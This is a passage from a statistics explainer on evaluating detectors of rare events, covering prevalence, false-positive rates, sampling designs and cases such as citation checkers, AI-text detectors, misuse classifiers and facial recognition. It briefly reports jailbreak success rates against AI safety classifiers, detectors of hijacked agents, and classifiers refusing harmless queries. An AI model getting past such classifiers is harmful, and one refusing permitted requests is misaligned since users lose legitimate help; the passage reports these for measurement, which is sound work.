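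False entries also distort research that uses the list. After quality checks, 473 false events and 308 real ones remained. The average price move five seconds after an event was 0.79 hundredths of a percent for the official dates and 0.48 for the detector's list, so the false events diluted the effect. But the ratio of the early move to the size of the move two hours later was higher for the detector's list, at 0.082 compared with 0.068 for the official dates, so false positives don't always make an estimated effect too small.

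### When nobody knows the prevalence

Often the prevalence in deployment is unknown. The simplest response is to calculate precision over the whole plausible range, and Brabec and colleagues recommend a logarithmic plot for this. For the detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01, a prevalence between 0.1% and 1% gives a precision between 8% and 48%. It can be easier to start with the precision required and calculate the minimum prevalence. If a team needs at least 20% of its alerts to be correct, the detector is good enough only where prevalence exceeds 0.28%. People may be able to agree on whether prevalence is above that figure even if they can't agree on its value.

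A team whose detector is already running also knows q, the share of cases it flags. It is tempting to use q as an estimate of prevalence, but Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that it is a bad one and gave the correction. True alerts make up πR of all cases and false alerts (1 − π)f, so q = πR + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f)/(R − f).

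The correction works well when positives are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-on packages for AI agents for security weaknesses and flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 packages with known answers, the scanner had a recall of 0.825 and a false-positive rate of 0.058. The corrected prevalence is 26.5%, close to the flagged rate because the misses and false alerts almost cancel out.

For rare events the two errors don't cancel. Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.90 flags 1.05% of cases in use:

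| False-positive rate f | Estimated prevalence | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1.00% | 0.06% | 5% |
| 1.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.10% | below 0 | impossible |

Nearly all the alerts are false, so the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers, and a relative error of 5% in f either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. Collecting more deployment data makes q more accurate but not f, which is measured on labelled negatives. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points here would take about 150,000 labelled negatives. They would also need to have the same mix as the negatives in deployment, or the error in f would exceed 0.05 points regardless of sample size.

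*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) illustrates the problem at a prevalence of a few percent, using an HIV survey in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. An earlier study of the test had found a recall of 0.941 and one false positive among 32 women without HIV. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on only 32 women. If none of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

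A negative estimate means that the assumed R and f could not have produced the observed share of alerts, except by chance. Some researchers set negative estimates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever its classifier flags less than 3.2% of cases, a threshold based on three false positives among 94 cases. Setting the estimate to zero avoids an impossible value but hides a useful warning, because a share of alerts well below f usually means that f was measured on the wrong negatives.

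The formula also magnifies any mismatch in R and f, because it divides by R − f. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers, where a "positive" is a correct answer and the prevalence is the graded model's accuracy. On biology questions, one grader had an R − f of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Reusing one model's R and f for the other saves labelling, but here it led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

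*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. Each day, a language model labels a sample of the content people saw. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeller with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate f of 0.1% would report 0.19%, nearly double. The team therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to keep f low. Human reviewers check a random part of each daily sample, so the team measures f on the same mix of content that the model labels. The team normally publishes the uncorrected share, and applies a correction once f exceeds about a tenth of that share.

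Pinterest's sampling method also makes it more efficient to measure rare content. An item is more likely to be sampled if it has more views or a higher risk score from another model. The team then divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items doesn't bias the result. In a simulation with a true prevalence of 0.48%, using the risk score raised the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. Relying too heavily on the score made the estimate worse, because a few items with tiny chances of selection then dominated it.

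There is a way to avoid f entirely. True alerts make up πR of all cases, and they are also the share of alerts that are correct multiplied by q, so

π = precision × q/R.

A team can measure precision by checking a random sample of its alerts. In the example above, where q is 1.05%, suppose 24 of 500 checked alerts turn out to be correct. The estimated precision is then 4.8% and the estimated prevalence is 0.056%, with an interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.08% for prevalence. This takes 500 labels instead of 150,000. The prevalence estimate still needs a recall that holds in deployment, but a 10% error in R changes it by only about 10%. The method can't be used before the detector is running, which is when people most want the number.

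### Rescaling probability scores

Many classifiers output a probability, and a probability is correct only for the prevalence it was calibrated at. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to convert it, under the same assumption that only the proportions of the classes change. Saerens and colleagues give the equivalent rule for any number of classes. With two classes it is simplest in odds. If π₀ is the old prevalence and π the new one,

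new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

On balanced data the old prior odds are 1, so adjusting a score only requires multiplying its odds by the new prior odds, which are 1 to 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. These become 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

| Probability on balanced data | Probability at a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
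| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

Rescaling, like the recalibration of court risk scores, doesn't make the detector better at telling positives from negatives. It matters when someone uses the score as a probability. If a miss is as harmful as 50 false alerts, the threshold for flagging a case is a probability of about 2%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that corresponds to a score of 95% from a model calibrated on balanced data. A team that set the threshold at 2% without rescaling would flag cases with a true probability as low as about 0.002%.

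Godau and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 medical-imaging tasks and tested them on balanced data, then on sets with up to 10 times as many cases in one class as in another. F1 differed between the balanced and imbalanced sets by as much as 0.46, and thresholds chosen on the balanced set did not suit the new ratio. Rescaling with an estimate of the new prevalence reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average, even when the estimate was slightly wrong, and needed no new labelled images. Only one of 53 papers that had used the same image collections mentioned recalibrating.

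*Temperature scaling*, a popular way to recalibrate neural networks, can't correct for a new prevalence. It divides the log odds by a constant, while a change in prevalence adds a constant to them (about −6.9 when going from balanced data to 0.1%). A model recalibrated only by temperature scaling on balanced data will therefore still give the wrong probabilities for a rare event.

Saerens and colleagues give a procedure for estimating the new prevalence when it is unknown. It starts from the prevalence in the training data, rescales every score in the unlabelled new data, takes the average rescaled score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and tested it on sets of 1,000 cases, with prevalences from 10% to 90%. At a true prevalence of 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%. Correcting the share of flagged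 cases, which is Rogan and Gladen's method when there are two classes, gave 18.1%. Rescaling the scores with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true prevalence.

Both estimates were too high, even though a prevalence of 10% is much higher than that of most of the events in question. The error in the second probably comes from measuring R and f on the training data, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new cases, so f was too low. The repeated rescaling also depends on how accurate the scores are. If the model gives each of many thousands of negatives slightly too much probability, the total excess could easily outweigh the contribution of the real positives at a prevalence of 0.1%.

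## How many negatives does it take to measure a small false-positive rate?

Forecasting precision for a rare event requires an accurate false-positive rate f, which is hard to measure when it is small. A detector with an f of 0.01% would probably flag none of 1,000 negatives, and so would a detector with twice that rate. If each of n negatives independently has the same chance f of triggering an alert, the number of false positives follows a binomial distribution with mean n·f and a standard deviation close to √(n·f). When 100 false positives are expected, the count will usually be within 20 of that, but when four are expected, any count from one to eight would not be unusual.

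The accuracy of the measurement therefore depends on the number of false positives, not directly on the number of negatives. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating speaker recognition, recommends Doddington's rule of 30, which is to have at least 30 false positives and 30 false negatives at the chosen threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, getting 30 false positives takes about 300,000 negatives. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about a third below the measured value to 43% above it.

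### The rule of three

A test with no false positives still puts an upper limit on f. The chance of seeing none in n negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no false positives can therefore be 95% confident that f is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far.

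To show that a false-positive rate is below 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, a tester needs 299, 2,995 or 29,956 negatives, respectively, with no false positives. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives these figures for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models, where the same arithmetic applies. The word-counting detector of hijacked agents flagged none of 825 negatives, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.36%.

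A good detector can easily fail such a test. If f is really 0.005%, the chance of no false positives in 30,000 negatives is only 22%. Testers can allow a few false positives and collect more negatives instead. In each row of this table, passing the test shows with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%:

| False positives allowed | Negatives needed | Chance that a detector with f = 0.005% passes |
|---|---|---|
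| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 46% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The tester has to choose the row before seeing the results. Someone who fixes the detector after each false positive and reruns it on the same negatives will eventually get no false positives, but the rule of three doesn't apply to that result.

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are only a few false positives. For three false positives in 30,000 negatives, it runs from below zero to 0.021%, and for zero false positives its width is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for test sets with fewer than a few hundred cases, but when errors are rare, even 30,000 cases can be too few. Exact binomial intervals avoid both problems.

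The rule of three also applies when the tester uses the negatives to set the threshold. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) describe this way of limiting false alerts in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*. If the threshold is just above the highest score among 999 human-written documents, a new human-written document has at most a 0.1% chance of triggering an alert. This limit applies to the average over all the sets of 999 documents the tester might have drawn. For any one set, there is a 37% chance that the false-positive rate f exceeds 0.1%, and the 95% limit is 0.3%, as the rule of three gives. To choose freely among 12 combinations of detector and text length, with the same 0.1% limit overall, Mandap and colleagues need at least 11,999 documents.

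### What the uncertainty does to precision

The next table converts some test results into precision at a prevalence of 0.01%, assuming a recall of exactly 0.90. The first row uses the rule of three, and the others use exact two-sided 95% intervals.

| Test result | f | Precision at 0.01% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 false positives in 30,000 | 0 to 0.010% | 47% to 100% |
| 3 in 30,000 | 0.002% to 0.029% | 24% to 81% |
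| 30 in 300,000 | 0.0067% to 0.014% | 39% to 57% |
| 300 in 3,000,000 | 0.0089% to 0.011% | 45% to 50% |

With three false positives in 30,000 negatives, the best estimate of precision is 47%, but the data are also consistent with most alerts being false or with four in five being correct.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a real case in which a new test for a genetic disorder had been negative for 13,000 babies before it came back positive for Casey, the daughter of one of the paper's authors. The disorder affects about one newborn in 250,000. If the false-positive rate f is 0, the probability that Casey has the disorder is 100%. If f is 3/13,000, the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability is 1.7%.

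To get a single estimate, Smith and colleagues combined the 13,000 results with what they already believed about such tests. Their main assumption was equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the new results gives a false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey was ill. The answer depends heavily on the assumption. Starting from the equivalent of 10 false positives in 10,000 tests gives a rate of one in 2,300 and a chance of about 0.9%, while a more optimistic assumption gives one in 30,000 and about 11%. All of these chances are far below 100%, which is useful for a worried parent to know. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy, so her result was the first false positive.

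### Negatives from the same source

The binomial calculation assumes that negatives are independent, but test sets often contain many from one user, author or template. A detector that wrongly flags one of a user's messages is likely to flag others of theirs. In the earlier example, 1% of harmless users triggered false alerts on a tenth of their messages and nobody else triggered any, so f was 0.1% per message. Suppose a tester collects 30,000 messages from 30 harmless users, 1,000 from each. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30 is in the 1% who trigger alerts. The tester would then see no false positives and conclude that f is below 0.01%, a tenth of its real value.

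Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In this example ρ is about 0.1 and the design effect about 100, so the 30,000 messages give about as much information as 300 independent ones. Taking one message from each of 30,000 users would avoid this loss. Kaur notes that even with only 25 test prompts per template, a ρ of 0.1 cuts the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size. Kaur also warns that using the effective size in a binomial formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation.

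The unit of counting can be unclear in published results too. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful results among 328 prompts. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

A common way to get a reliable interval is the *cluster bootstrap*. With 300 users, it draws 300 users at random, with replacement, and calculates f from all their messages, counting a user's messages again each time that user is drawn. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*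 (2026) does the same with 10,000 repetitions. Where only an overall rate for 670 generated texts had been kept, the paper calculated the interval as if there were 52 cases, the number of prompts, which makes it roughly 3.6 times as wide as an interval based on 670.

Resampling doesn't give a useful confidence interval when the test has no false positives, because every resample has none either and the interval runs from zero to zero. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied this problem for software that decides whether two photos show the same person. With 50 people and five photos of each, there are 30,625 pairs of photos of different people, but each photo is in 245 of them, so one person whose face is easily confused with others causes many false positives.

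Their simulations tested six kinds of interval. One popular bootstrap draws people at random and keeps every comparison that involves them, including comparisons with people it didn't draw. In large samples it captures only about a quarter of the variance of the false-match rate, so its intervals are about half as wide as they should be. A version that keeps only comparisons among the people drawn worked well at high error rates but not near zero. The only method that was reliable throughout was the Wilson interval, adjusted for dependence, with an effective sample size of at least half the number of people. For 50 people that minimum is 25, so with no false matches the upper limit would be 13%, compared with 0.013% if all 30,625 pairs were independent. The 13% limit is very cautious, but 50 people are too few to estimate a rate of one in 10,000 well.

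### Positives hidden among the negatives

Larger sets of negatives are harder to label correctly. A tester who takes 30,000 cases from ordinary traffic and labels them all negative will include some positives. Suppose 0.1% of them, or 30 cases, are positive. A detector with a recall of 0.90 flags 27 of these, and the tester counts them as false positives, which adds 0.09 percentage points to the measured rate. If the true f is 0.01%, the measured f is about 0.10%, ten times too high. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the tester would predict a precision of 47% when the real figure is 90%.

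The added error equals the share of mislabelled cases times recall, so it is larger for detectors with higher recall. A second detector with a recall of 0.50 and a true f of 0.03% would have a measured f of 0.08% on the same set. It would appear to raise fewer false alerts than the first detector, although it raises three times as many.

Labelling errors can be very common among apparent false positives. *MExAS* (2026) tests how well AI agents find every document that fits a request. In a check of 1,000 randomly chosen "false positives", 58.5% were labelling errors in the original data, where the agent had returned a correct document. *MExAS* argues that this doesn't affect the agents' ranking because they all faced the same examples. That is true only if the errors penalize the agents about equally, and an agent that finds more of the correct but unlabelled documents is penalized more.

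Checking flagged negatives by hand takes little work because there are few of them. *MalTool* (2026) reports that some scanners for malicious AI-agent tools flagged 30% to over 50% of real-world tools presumed harmless. To check whether these were false positives, two of its authors inspected a random sample of 200 flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious. By the rule of three, at most about 1.5% of the flagged tools could be malicious (at 95% confidence), assuming the inspectors would have recognized a malicious tool.

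If testers check only the flagged cases, though, they correct only the label errors that count against the detector. Suppose the test set also has 100 labelled positives, and a detector with a recall of 0.50 finds 50 of them. It also flags 15 of the 30 hidden positives, and the testers relabel those 15. Recall now appears to be 65/115, or 57%, because the 15 hidden positives it missed still count as negatives. The corrected f is accurate, but the recall calculation should leave out the new positives. Relabelling with one detector's alerts also favours that detector over its rivals, because hidden positives that only the rivals flag still count as false positives.

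The choice of cases for review affects agreement figures in the same way. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) evaluates detectors of behaviours in recordings of AI agents. One author reviewed 90 of 180 recordings, chosen partly by what the detectors had flagged, and the paper says that the resulting agreement describes only those 90. One detector, which judged whether an agent had verified its answer, disagreed with the reviewer in 14 of 81 comparable cases (83% agreement). The reviewer found no verification in 75 of the 81, so a rule that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. Two other reviewers, who couldn't see any labels, judged 40 recordings chosen at random, which is a better design.

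Other negatives are certain because of when they were written, such as the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays that Isley and colleagues used. But they couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

### Measuring a detector on live traffic

Once a detector is running, you can measure its precision by reviewing a random sample of its alerts. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed positives are among the cases that nobody reviews.

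Suppose a detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01% sees a million cases a day, 100 of them positive. It raises 190 alerts, 90 of them correct, which is few enough for a team to check them all. The other 10 positives are among 999,810 unflagged cases. If the team labels 30,000 of those at random, it will most likely find no positives. By the rule of three, up to 100 could remain, so the team could conclude only that recall is at least about 47%.

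A check of unflagged cases works better when misses are common. *MCPHunt* (2026) tests whether AI agents leak sensitive data from one service to another, using a detector that looks for exact copies of the data. The researchers sampled 150 of the 698 recordings that had sensitive data but no alert. A judge with a broader definition of disclosure found disclosure in 12 of them, or 8.0% (95% interval 4.6% to 13.5%). The researchers declined to call this a miss rate because there was only one judge and its verdicts weren't ground truth. That was sensible, because a judge that wrongly flagged 8% of harmless recordings would have produced the same result even if the detector had missed nothing.

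### Sampling designs that save labels

Teams can save labels by sampling some kinds of cases more heavily than others and then correcting for it. The simplest version is *stratified sampling* by the detector's own decision. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how to do this for classifiers that sort messages in Yahoo Mail. They label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged emails. If q is the share of all emails that the classifier flags, p its precision and m the share of unflagged emails that are positive, then

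recall = q·p/(q·p + (1 − q)·m).

Their illustrative classifier flags 3.2% of emails. Labelling 5,000 emails at random gives a precision of 86.3% ± 5.3 points and a recall of 56.1% ± 6.2 points. A stratified sample of 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails brings both margins within the team's target of 5 points. Purely random sampling would need about 7,700 labels to reach that margin for recall, so stratifying saves about 40%. Labelling more flagged emails always makes the precision estimate more accurate, but the best mix for estimating recall still puts 94% of the labels on unflagged emails, because most of the uncertainty is about missed positives.

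About 5% of those emails were positive. For the detector with a million cases a day, the same formulas require labels for about 1.2 million unflagged cases to measure recall to within 5 points. When misses are this rare, knowing only whether a case triggered an alert is not enough.

*Importance sampling*, the method behind Pinterest's prevalence estimates, also uses the score to decide which cases to label. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents a method of this kind for evaluating software that matches records of the same thing across two databases, such as one product in two shops' catalogues. Nearly all pairs of records are non-matches, with up to 3,381 for each match in the paper's data.

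The OASIS method first groups pairs with similar scores, usually into 30 to 60 groups, and guesses the share of matches in each. It then chooses a pair, gets a label for it, updates the guess for that group and adjusts the sampling. Among unflagged pairs, the chance of selection is roughly proportional to the square root of the estimated probability of a match, so a pair with a 1% probability is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a 0.01% probability. A small part of the sampling remains purely random so that every group has some chance of selection.

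Marchant and Rubinstein ran each method 1,000 times on every data set. At an imbalance of about 3,000 to 1, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than the alternatives to estimate F1 with the same accuracy. Random sampling often gave no estimate until it had used many labels, because F1 is undefined until the sample contains a match or a predicted match. Grouping pairs by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size did little better than random sampling. On a balanced set of tweets, all the methods performed about the same.

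Discarding cases instead of weighting them can make estimates much less accurate. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded positives to simulate a 2% attack rate. The resulting interval for one detector was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from weighting, which is equivalent to throwing away about five sixths of the data.

These savings depend on the missed positives having fairly high scores. In the example with a million cases, suppose nine of the ten misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases. Labelling those 10,000 would find all nine and give an estimated recall of 91%. The tenth miss has a low score, and there could be more like it. If the team also labels a random 30,000 of the remaining 990,000 cases and finds no positives, there could still be up to 99 positives among the 990,000.

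## What happens when detectors are used on rare events?

Few people who run a detector of rare events know its recall, its false-positive rate and the prevalence all at once. Benchmark builders measure recall and the false-positive rate but have to guess the prevalence. Police forces check their alerts but can't count the wanted people the detector missed. Some published precisions therefore come from checking alerts, while others are calculated with R/(R + k·f) from an assumed prevalence, and the accuracy of the calculated ones depends on that assumption.

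### Citation checkers

Language models sometimes invent references, and scientific conferences now run software to find them in submitted papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well such software works on 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real. Nearly all the real ones cite papers from five large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 each contain one of 14 kinds of error, such as an identifier that leads nowhere, a swapped author list or a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. Kim and colleagues made most of these by altering real references or asking language models to invent them, and took 108 from actual incidents.

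The table shows some results on the main test set of 1,119 references. Recall and the false-positive rate are measured, and precision is calculated for a conference where 2% of references are false.

| Checker | Recall | f | Precision if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the paper's identifier (DOI) | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 10.7% |
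| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 2.6% |
| Two-stage checker | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% |

In the test set, 54% of the references are false, and GPT-5.1's precision is about 0.71. If only 2% were false, about 24 of every 25 references it flagged would be genuine. The DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate of the five single checkers but ranks third in precision, because it misses 78% of the false references.

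Other researchers found similar error rates on a different set of references. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of 467 fabricated references from published papers but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine ones (48%).

The false-positive rates in the table are also unstable. Rewording the prompt moved a single model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the order of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 0.072 in May 2026 and 0.154 in September, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 0.411 to 0.759 on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, because it tends to flag papers it doesn't recognize. A conference would check many such papers, since authors cite recent work.

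When GPT-5.1 could look references up in three databases, its recall rose to 0.967, but its false-positive rate also rose, to 0.478. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though every database is missing some real references.

The two-stage checker did much better. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater checks every reference first, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) investigates only those the program can't settle. Kim and colleagues warn that they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so they treat its results as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking. On a second test set, the two-stage checker's false-positive rate was 0.058, which would reduce its precision from 35% to 26% when 2% of references are positives. If real papers cited with wrong details don't count as hallucinations, bibtex-updater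 does better alone than with the language model.

The assumed 2% is probably too high. The detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. That is 1.1% of papers, and a paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that are fabricated must be much lower.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, measured the share of fabricated citations in 50 survey papers about language models. The first version of the study, from January 2026, reported that 17% of citations led to no existing work. İlter withdrew that result in November because the original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text had damaged many genuine identifiers. İlter then took the references from the papers' source files, checked them automatically against several databases and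 reviewed by hand all 326 that remained in doubt. Thirteen of the 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated.

| Rule for flagging a reference | Flagged | Fabricated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: no matching record | 939 | 0 | 0% |
| New version: no record, or the identifier belongs to another work | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| New version: anything left in doubt | 326 | 13 | 4% |

These precisions are measured. The middle rule is the most precise of the three, but it missed eight of the 13 fabrications because their titles resembled those of real papers. İlter reviewed only the references that failed at least one automatic check, so fabrications that passed them all may have been missed. İlter's interval for the fabrication rate, 0.08% to 0.25%, is too narrow because it treats references as independent, when 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers.

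The checkers in the first table would have far lower precision at a prevalence of 0.14% than at 2%. GPT-5.1's precision would be about 0.3%, and the two-stage checker's about 3.7%.

Conferences have dealt with false alerts by having people check every alert. In a review of its own conference, ICLR (2026) describes a program that extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in databases and on the web. ICLR says the program had a "significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. For example, it would flag a cited paper if the submission gave its foreign title in English translation. At least three people reviewed each submission with flagged references, and ICLR rejected those with confirmed fabrications but allowed appeals. The computational linguistics conference ACL (2026) also had people check the automatic flags, then removed more than 100 papers it had already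 accepted.

Checking flagged items can take a lot of work. ICLR received 19,525 submissions. If each had 50 references and 0.14% were fabricated, a checker with the two-stage system's recall and false-positive rate would find about 1,400 fabrications and flag about 36,000 genuine references. If false flags were independent, about 85% of papers with no fabricated references would have at least one reference flagged.

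### AI-text detectors

Current detectors of AI-written text have much lower false-positive rates than the citation checkers. As noted earlier, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants to an American master's programme. Turnitin reports a rate of 1.3% for native writers, and Pangram reports one below 0.1%. The next table shows the precision at each of these rates, assuming a recall of 0.90.

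| f | 0.1% of texts are AI-written | 1% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 0.8% | 10% | 53% | 98% |
| 1.3% | 6% | 41% | 97% |

Schnell (2026) warns in *Who Wrote This?* against reading a result such as "98% AI-generated" as a precision. The figure may be the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a score that the company calibrated on a population with a quite different prevalence of AI-written text.

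AI-written text is now common in some places. NeurIPS (2026) allowed AI use in its position-paper track only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The detector Pangram gave its maximum score to 28.2% of the 969 submissions, which means it classified every stretch of 250 to 350 words as AI-generated. The chairs then tested Pangram on 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it flagged less than half of the text in each. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, but that would explain at most 18 of the roughly 273 papers with the maximum score. If the old papers are a fair sample of papers that followed the AI policy, at least 93% of the maximum scores were therefore correct.

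The same detector's alerts are less reliable where AI text is rare. The chairs also ran Pangram on a sample of 996 submissions to the conference's 2025 track on data sets, and about four papers (0.4%) had the maximum score. If Pangram's false-positive rate were 0.1%, one of those four would probably be a false alert.

The 2022 papers, though, include none that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI, which count as negatives under this policy and are harder to classify. The chairs tested the permitted uses on ten short passages and Pangram flagged none, but ten passages can't rule out a false-positive rate of 26%. As a precaution, the chairs switched to shorter stretches of about 100 words, which lowered the scores, and accepted that this would miss more AI-written papers. They then rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) outright. For another 123, they asked for evidence, such as a version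 history, that the authors had written the paper themselves.

ICLR was more cautious with its more than 75,000 peer reviews. It ran two detectors and told the responsible editors only about reviews that both flagged as entirely AI-generated. The editors then treated the flag as one sign among others of a poor review.

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's in August 2023 and explained why in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and at the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin claimed, about 750 would have been wrongly flagged. Curtin University in Australia switched off the same feature in January 2026.

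Vanderbilt's argument doesn't depend much on prevalence. If 30% of the 75,000 papers were AI-written and the detector caught 90% of them, its precision would be 97%, but it would still wrongly flag 525 papers by honest students. When the accusation is cheating, the number of people wrongly accused matters as well as the share of accusations that are right. A high prevalence raises that share far more than it reduces the number of people wrongly accused.

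### Misuse classifiers on AI systems

AI companies run classifiers that detect dangerous requests, such as those for help with weapons, and block the answers. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a very low false-positive rate affects many users. Anthropic has published figures for two versions of its *constitutional classifiers*, which it trains from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

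Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an automated test of the first version, using prompts designed to get forbidden answers out of the company's model, Claude. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but Claude also refused more harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that increase at 0.38 percentage points, though the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. For the second version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, about an eighth of the first version's increase. The new version runs a first check that takes little compute on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

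| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless queries refused (measured) | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per million harmless queries (calculated) | 3,800 | 500 |
| Precision if one query in 10,000 is harmful (calculated) | 2.4% | 16% |

The last row assumes a recall of 0.95 for both versions, which is roughly what the first version achieved on test prompts. Nobody knows the recall of either version on real attempts. The prevalence of one in 10,000 is also only an example.

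The 0.05% figure may overstate the false-positive rate, because some of the refused queries may have been harmful. A rate this low is hard to measure, since it takes about 60,000 harmless queries to observe the 30 wrongful refusals needed under Doddington's rule.

A precision of 16% seems tolerable when the classifier only refuses queries, since a user refused by mistake loses a single answer and can ask again. The same precision would be unacceptable if Anthropic banned every user whose query the classifier stopped.

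### Live facial recognition

London's Metropolitan Police puts cameras in busy streets and compares each passing face with a watchlist, which in 2026 usually had 17,000 to 19,000 people on it. Software gives each comparison a similarity score, and a score of at least 0.64 raises an alert. Officers then decide whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results of every deployment. From January to 7 September, the cameras saw about 4.1 million faces and raised about 2,400 alerts, of which the police recorded 13 as false. For the year to September 2025, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The British Transport Police tried the technology at London railway stations in 2026, and by June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches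 by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but its figures make a useful comparison:

| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to 7 September 2026 | 4.1 million | 2,400 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
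| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

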